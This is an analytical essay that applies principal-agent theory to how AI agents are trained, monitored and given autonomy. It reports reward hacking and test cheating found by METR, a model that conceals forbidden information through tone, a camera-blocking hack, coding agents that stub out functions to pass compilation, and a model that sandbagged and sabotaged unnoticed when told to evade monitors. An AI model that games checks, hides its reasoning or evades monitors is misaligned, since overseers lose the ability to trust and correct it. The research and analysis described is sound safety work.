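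Both cases arose during testing, so they do not prove that outcome-based training caused the behaviour. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Training on outcomes would reinforce cheating whenever it earned a high score and went unnoticed, but it is not yet known how often this happened with these models.

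### Written reasoning as an observable input

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This lets developers observe an input that is hidden from an employer, who can watch what a manager does but cannot read his thoughts. Developers can often read that a model intends to cheat before it does so. However, Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not necessarily represent the process inside the model.

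OpenAI reads this reasoning but tries not to reward or punish it. In guidelines from September 2026, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company says that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning but should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Separate monitors can read the reasoning and alert staff. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that these monitors now cover all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs.

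Keeping the two apart matters because a model can respond to a penalty on its reasoning either by behaving better or by writing less down. Suppose a model cheats 100 times and states its plan in 80 of those cases, so a monitor catches 80 and misses 20. If the developer penalises stated plans, the model might stop cheating in 40 of the 80 cases and keep cheating without stating its plan in the other 40. Cheating then falls from 100 cases to 60, but the monitor misses all 60, three times as many as before.

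In the economic models, a principal who can observe a useful input normally gains by rewarding it. Written reasoning is different because the agent can easily change it without changing its actions, so the reasoning is more useful as evidence when the agent's reward doesn't depend on it.

AI developers have found it difficult to keep a model's reasoning out of its score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had accidentally seen some recent models' reasoning. Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that the exposure had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

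The reasoning may still become less informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as describing a "substantial decrease".

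OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on a measure of this control, up from 16.1 percent for Sol. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text.

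These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show Astra's abilities more than its tendencies. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

The two results are hard to interpret together, because fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitor detects less of what it does. METR had raised this difficulty before Astra's release, in its report on Sol. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, and it credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the written reasoning. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since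 they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer can create some pressure to avoid detection even if no grader reads the reasoning, for example by repeatedly revising its training until the monitors raise fewer alarms.

OpenAI expects the problem to grow. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek news site InfoCom, reports that the company has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI therefore wants the ability to monitor a model to be the main test before any developer crosses the first of several proposed capability limits.

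### Rewarding the overseer's forecast

Another approach rewards each step by how useful an overseer expects it to be, regardless of what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this method, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), at Google DeepMind to deal with reward hacks that take several steps, where an early step sets up a later one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action with the highest value of

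reward now + expected future rewards

A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval of an action is her estimate of how much it improves future prospects. Training never credits earlier steps with later rewards, so the agent gains nothing in training from preparing a hack. The overseer only has to avoid approving the preparatory steps, even if she cannot detect the hack itself, and she has no reason to approve them if they look pointless to her.

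Step scores alone do not have this effect. In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one score for whether the tests were valid and correct, and another for how many of them the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, because these made the second score easier to earn. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. MONA used the same scores but produced a lower measured reward and better code.

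In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model passed on the forbidden information, the applicant's nationality, through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then used the difference to decide. The monitor rarely flagged this. The MONA model did not use nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

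The experiment shows that a model can learn to conceal information under ordinary training, but not that the monitor's penalty on what the model wrote caused the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still concealed it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

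In the third experiment, a simple simulated agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. If the honest solution takes 10 moves and the hack takes 30, the honest solution earns 0.90 and the hack earns 1.70. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned the hack. The MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward and the overseer's forecasts assigned it no value. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to those forecasts, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task well, but it still did so without cheating over a range of planning horizons.

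The forecasts must not depend on what actually happens. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and recording the result. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, so the hack returned. The easier way to produce step scores, which is to complete a solution many times and count the successes, has the same weakness.

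MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing the expected answers directly into code. It also keeps an agent from discovering good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise, because the agent learns only what she approves of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move made in 2016 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing system. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it.

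In Prendergast's terms, the principal gives up some of the benefit of the agent's superior knowledge to avoid a flawed measure of output. As in the earlier two-activity example, the agent's choice is worth more when the score that guides it correlates more closely with the true payoffs, so the principal should reward either the measured result or the overseer's forecast, whichever has the higher correlation. If the errors in the measured result have the same spread as the true payoffs, its correlation is 0.71, and only a very good forecast should replace it. If the errors have twice that spread, the correlation falls to 0.45, and the forecast of a moderately well-informed overseer would be a better basis for reward.

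In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still look for reward hacking directly. The first reason is less convincing for the most capable models after the Hugging Face attack, and the second is weaker because Astra is harder to monitor.

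## How much discretion AI agents are given in use, and how they are judged

Once developers release an agent, its users decide how much to let it do alone. They can approve every action, approve a plan and leave the rest to the agent, or look only at the finished work. Prendergast's theory predicts that users will approve fewer steps when they are less sure of the right method, provided they can check the result. Most of the evidence comes from software development, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record what they approve.

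### Measured autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI model, from late 2025 and early 2026. The interactions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and from agents that businesses had built on Claude. For the business-built agents, the researchers examined individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email.

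On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87 percent of the businesses' tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. The difference is in the direction Prendergast's theory predicts, but the right method for a complex task isn't necessarily uncertain. Writing a compiler takes many steps, though programmers have known for decades how to do it. Anthropic suggests two explanations that don't depend on who knows the right method: approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

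The figures are also rough, because Claude itself labelled how complex each task was and whether a person was involved. The researchers checked its labels by hand and found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper bounds.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action beforehand.

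Trust may not explain all of this change. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run.

The reasons users gave for interrupting suggest that they often know something the agent does not. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). Claude Code also stopped to ask users for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent).

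When the agent stops to let the user choose a method, the arrangement resembles the version of Prendergast's model in which the agent proposes activities and the principal picks one, which makes judging by results less necessary. The agent does this on some tasks where the theory expects the user to delegate that choice. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so these stops reflect the developer's design as well as the users' wishes. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a similar approach for very uncertain work, with people stepping in when a problem arises instead of at fixed checkpoints.

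### Approving steps and approving plans

Users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which gives no sample sizes. The high approval rate alone does not prove that people stopped paying attention, because most single actions are probably harmless.

Still, differences in what users know can explain the gap. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and the user can compare it with what she wants. A single command may mean little to her without the rest of the work. She therefore keeps control of the decision she can judge and delegates the rest, much as Jensen and Meckling would expect. Many users evidently know more about what the agent should do than headquarters does in Prendergast's Armenia example.

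Anthropic also tested how well people notice a dangerous step. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model examines each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. People caught only six that the automated check missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

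The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also commissioned the study and sells the product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to approve every few steps will not make them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the automated check stops attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

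In August 2026 Anthropic replaced manual approval with the automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It does not assess whether an action is a good way to do the task, so the agent chooses its method within limits and the user judges the result. Anthropic made the change because manual approval took up time and caught little, which is an argument about monitoring costs.

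### A rewrite that came with its own tests

Bun is a program for running and testing JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose rules prevent many memory errors. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

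Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. In a separate post, Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that had not yet been published. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic already uses the new version in its own product.

Sumner made the large decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once and to copy the old program's structure instead of designing a better one. He then spent about three hours with Claude working out a guide for turning common Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for errors and departures from the guide, and another applied their corrections. When something kept going wrong, Sumner changed the agents'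 instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

There was therefore little uncertainty about the right method. The old program showed what each part of the new one should do, and the agents had a guide to follow in writing it.

The result could be measured unusually well. Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks and were written in a language that worked with either version of the program. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were running, since an agent could have passed by skipping them.

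The agents did game an easier measure. At an earlier stage, Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, which means converting source code into a form a computer can run. Some of them replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors without producing a working program. Sumner responded with a rule about how the work was done, telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The practice stopped within hours.

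Even the full set of tests missed some mistakes, and Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced and his team later fixed. In one, a necessary line of code sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs, so the line ran on developers' machines but not on users'.

This case supports the idea that people give agents more freedom when they can check results easily and reliably, but it gives little support to the idea that uncertainty about the method leads them to do so. Sumner also monitored both steps and results, as the principal does in Raith's model. The project would have been much closer to Prendergast's theory if Sumner had asked the agents to make Bun more stable by any method they liked and judged them by the number of crashes.

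### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how supervision changed when a whole mid-sized software company, rather than a single project, adopted agents. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the main code.

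The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests each a month. By April 2026 the average had more than doubled to 44.3, and the company had labelled about 90 percent of that month's pull requests as written by AI. Code review also changed considerably over the same period.

| Share of pull requests | Before (%) | After (%) |
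|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39 | about 21 |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50 | about 50 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19 | about 84 |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Together these figures imply that the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, so people reviewed more pull requests than before but a smaller share of the total.

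Code review falls between monitoring steps and judging results, because a reviewer checks how a change works as well as whether it works. The company's behaviour would fit Prendergast's theory fairly well if it had replaced review with a good measure of results, but the measures in the study are weak. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and soon after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but note that neither measure captures hidden defects, system failures or code that will be hard to maintain.

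A shortage of reviewers explains the decline in review better than the agents' superior knowledge does. If managers had relaxed review because agents knew more, review should have fallen mainly for the agents' work. But when He and colleagues compared code changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to receive a human review, and their reviews took about 20 percent longer. The company applied the AI label itself and may have applied it more often to safer changes, which weakens the comparison.

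The company had also turned a measure of output into a target, which might have encouraged developers to split their work into smaller pull requests. He and colleagues found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61, which makes this kind of gaming unlikely. However, a count of pull requests does not measure the value of the extra code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But weighting by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a small number of very productive people caused it.

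The study classes some contributors as "fleet operators", a term that suggests they run many agents at once. The review rate for their work fell below 30 percent, from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Even then, their work was reviewed less than that of other contributors. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise well. They argue that someone needs to find out how many agents an expert can oversee before fatigue leads to too many errors.

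### Paying for resolved conversations

Some companies that sell AI agents for customer service charge for results. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes how the software company Intercom charges for Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions. A business pays $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. For sales enquiries, it pays $9.99 when Fin identifies a promising buyer and directs them to the next step.

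It is hard to decide what counts as resolved. Under Intercom's terms, a conversation is resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom now calls these "confirmed" and "assumed" resolutions, but an April 2025 version of its terms called them "hard" and "soft". Stripe's promotional page *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* gives a more flattering description, in which Intercom charges only when the customer confirms that the answer worked.

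A frustrated customer who leaves after an answer therefore counts as a success. A customer who asks for a person and then stops replying when Fin requests more information sometimes counts as one too. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, and it charges nothing when Fin passes a customer to a person because the customer asked for one or seemed frustrated.

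Suppose Fin answers 100 customers and helps 60 of them. Of the other 40, 25 ask for a person and 15 give up. The business pays for 75 resolutions, because customers who give up are counted as resolved. That costs $74.25, or about $1.24 for each customer who got help. If a change to Fin made it harder to reach a person and ten more customers gave up, the business would pay Intercom another $9.90 although Fin had helped nobody else. Intercom has reasons not to exploit this, since the business can set its own rules for passing customers to staff and can stop using Fin.

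Zendesk, which sells similar agents, has a stricter test. If the customer does not follow up within 72 hours, Zendesk uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent satisfied the request. Conversations that pass are labelled "verified" resolutions and the rest "contained" ones. Zendesk says that under terms from March 2025, conversations that failed the check did not use up the resolutions a business had paid for. This is better than counting a request as resolved whenever the customer stops replying, but Zendesk supplies the model, and a conversation may not show whether a promised refund arrived.

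Buyers dispute these counts. One customer objected on Zendesk's help site that Zendesk had counted a message sent outside business hours as a resolution, although the message only said that the office was closed and linked to a contact form. A forum moderator advised the customer to redesign the process so that the system would record a transfer to a human agent. The customer would then be changing how it handled enquiries to suit Zendesk's measure.

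Uncertainty about the right steps seems a poor explanation for these contracts, even though they look like output-based pay. The business supplies the material from which Fin answers, can write procedures for Fin to follow and can read the conversations afterwards. One of the billable "outcomes" is the completion of a procedure that the business wrote and that ends with Fin handing the customer to a person. Paying for this is closer to paying an employee for following prescribed steps than for producing a result.

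Paying per resolution probably helps with a different kind of uncertainty, whether the agent is any good, because a buyer who pays only for successes loses less if the product fails. The protection is incomplete, since businesses that use Fin with another company's software must commit to at least 50 resolutions a month and, according to Intercom, lose any they do not use.

The seller can also bear the risk more easily than an employee could. If Fin resolves 60 percent of 10,000 unrelated conversations, Intercom earns $5,940 on average, with a standard deviation of about $49, less than 1 percent of the average. Most of the noise cancels out over thousands of small tasks, so the standard theory's objection to output-based pay is weak here.

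### Work whose results are harder to check

If a good measure of results matters as much as the theory implies, agents should have less freedom in fields where checking is difficult. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, software engineering accounted for nearly half, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic points out that people can run and test a program, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The concentration in software fits the prediction, but software engineers were also the first to build and use such agents widely. The figures also measure where people use agents, not how much freedom those agents have.

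Research is a useful test because it includes both kinds of work. The more autonomous agent activities in the sample included entering machine-learning models in data science competitions, where the organisers had already chosen how to score them. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, lets research agents work overnight to improve scores on its evaluations and then has people review the resulting code. In both cases the agent may know better than its user which changes will raise the score, and the user can see whether the score rose. Of the cases here, these are probably the closest to Prendergast's model.

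Neither example covers the parts of research that are hard to measure, such as choosing a worthwhile question or deciding whether an improvement matters outside the test. An agent that raised its score by exploiting flaws in the evaluation would look successful until somebody examined its work, so the morning review is still useful.

### The limits that developers and lawmakers keep

Anthropic estimates that 80 percent of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible. Few clusters of tasks combined high risk with high autonomy, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests. People therefore seem to limit agents where mistakes would be serious, although the low share of irreversible actions may only mean that most tasks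 do not require any.

The automated check in Claude Code should never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside destination. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent returns to asking for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its own experiment suggests that people often miss dangerous commands.

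Willison would put more weight on limiting what agents can access. He wants to run agents without the data or tools that could cause harm if an attacker misled them. Such limits work even if nobody can judge the agent's steps, and they also protect people whose losses are not counted in the agent's score, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. But they prevent the agent from using good methods that require the withheld data or tools.

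Lawmakers can require people to approve particular steps or only to be able to intervene, and the European Union's AI Act mostly does the latter. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, including those used in recruitment and credit scoring, providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing their use can understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The Act requires stronger measures where the risk and the system's autonomy are greater. It prescribes one approval step, for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

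Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, saying this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision, but people's tendency to approve almost everything supports its argument. That tendency is also a problem for the Act's approach, because a person who can stop a system may not notice when she should.

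### Other causes of growing autonomy

Users might give agents more freedom because it saves time, because the agents have improved, or because their competitors are doing it. Each of these reasons could increase autonomy even if users knew the right method for every task.

There is good evidence that people want to save time. Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automated check produced about 25 percent more pull requests, although busier teams may have been more likely to adopt it. The fall in human review at the company He and colleagues studied also looks like a response to a lack of time.

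The evidence on capability is harder to interpret. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It grew smoothly instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model, and the company infers that capability was not the only cause. But users may switch to a new model over several months, which would also smooth the trend. He et al. had this problem when they tried to measure how each new model affected output. A made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

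The evidence from Anthropic's own staff is somewhat clearer. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. More successful agents seem to have needed less help, though the staff were also gaining experience with the tool.

Competition has led some employers to insist that their staff use AI. A study by He and colleagues cites Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. At the company they studied, output changed little when the chief technology officer announced the goal. It rose mainly as each developer began using AI and gained experience, though the announcement may have encouraged people to start.

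The explanations can all be partly true, but they differ about where autonomy should grow most.

| Cause | Where autonomy should grow most | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The user does not know the right method (Prendergast) | Tasks where the agent knows more than the user and she can check the result | Experts and novices leave the same agent equally free to choose its method |
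| Saved labour | Tasks with many steps, including routine ones | Short tasks with an uncertain method get more freedom than long routine ones |
| Greater capability | Tasks that a new model does better, soon after users switch to it | A better model gets no more freedom from the same user on the same tasks |
| Competition | Firms whose rivals use agents heavily, even where results are hard to check | Firms with and without such rivals give agents the same freedom |

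A user might take 30 seconds to approve each step of an agent's work. Renaming files throughout a large program might take 400 steps, so letting the agent work alone would save her 200 minutes, even though she knows exactly how to do the job. Choosing how to organise a new database might take ten steps and save her only five minutes, but she may have no idea which design is best. If users give agents freedom mainly to save labour, she will give the agent more freedom with the files. Prendergast's theory predicts more freedom with the database, provided that she can test how well it works. Anthropic's measure of complexity cannot separate these explanations, because it does not distinguish long tasks from uncertain ones.

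The change to Claude Code's default settings in August 2026 offers a way to test Prendergast's theory. It gave agents more freedom on individual and team plans without changing what anyone knew about their work, while large companies on enterprise plans still had to turn the new setting on. A researcher could record which users went back to approving each step, and on which tasks. The theory predicts that they would do so mainly where they knew the right method better than the agent did. If they only wanted to save time, they would do so mainly on short tasks, where approval is quick. The two groups of customers differ in many other ways, so the researcher would need to compare each user's behaviour before and after the change. The researcher would also need a separate measure of how well each user understood the task.
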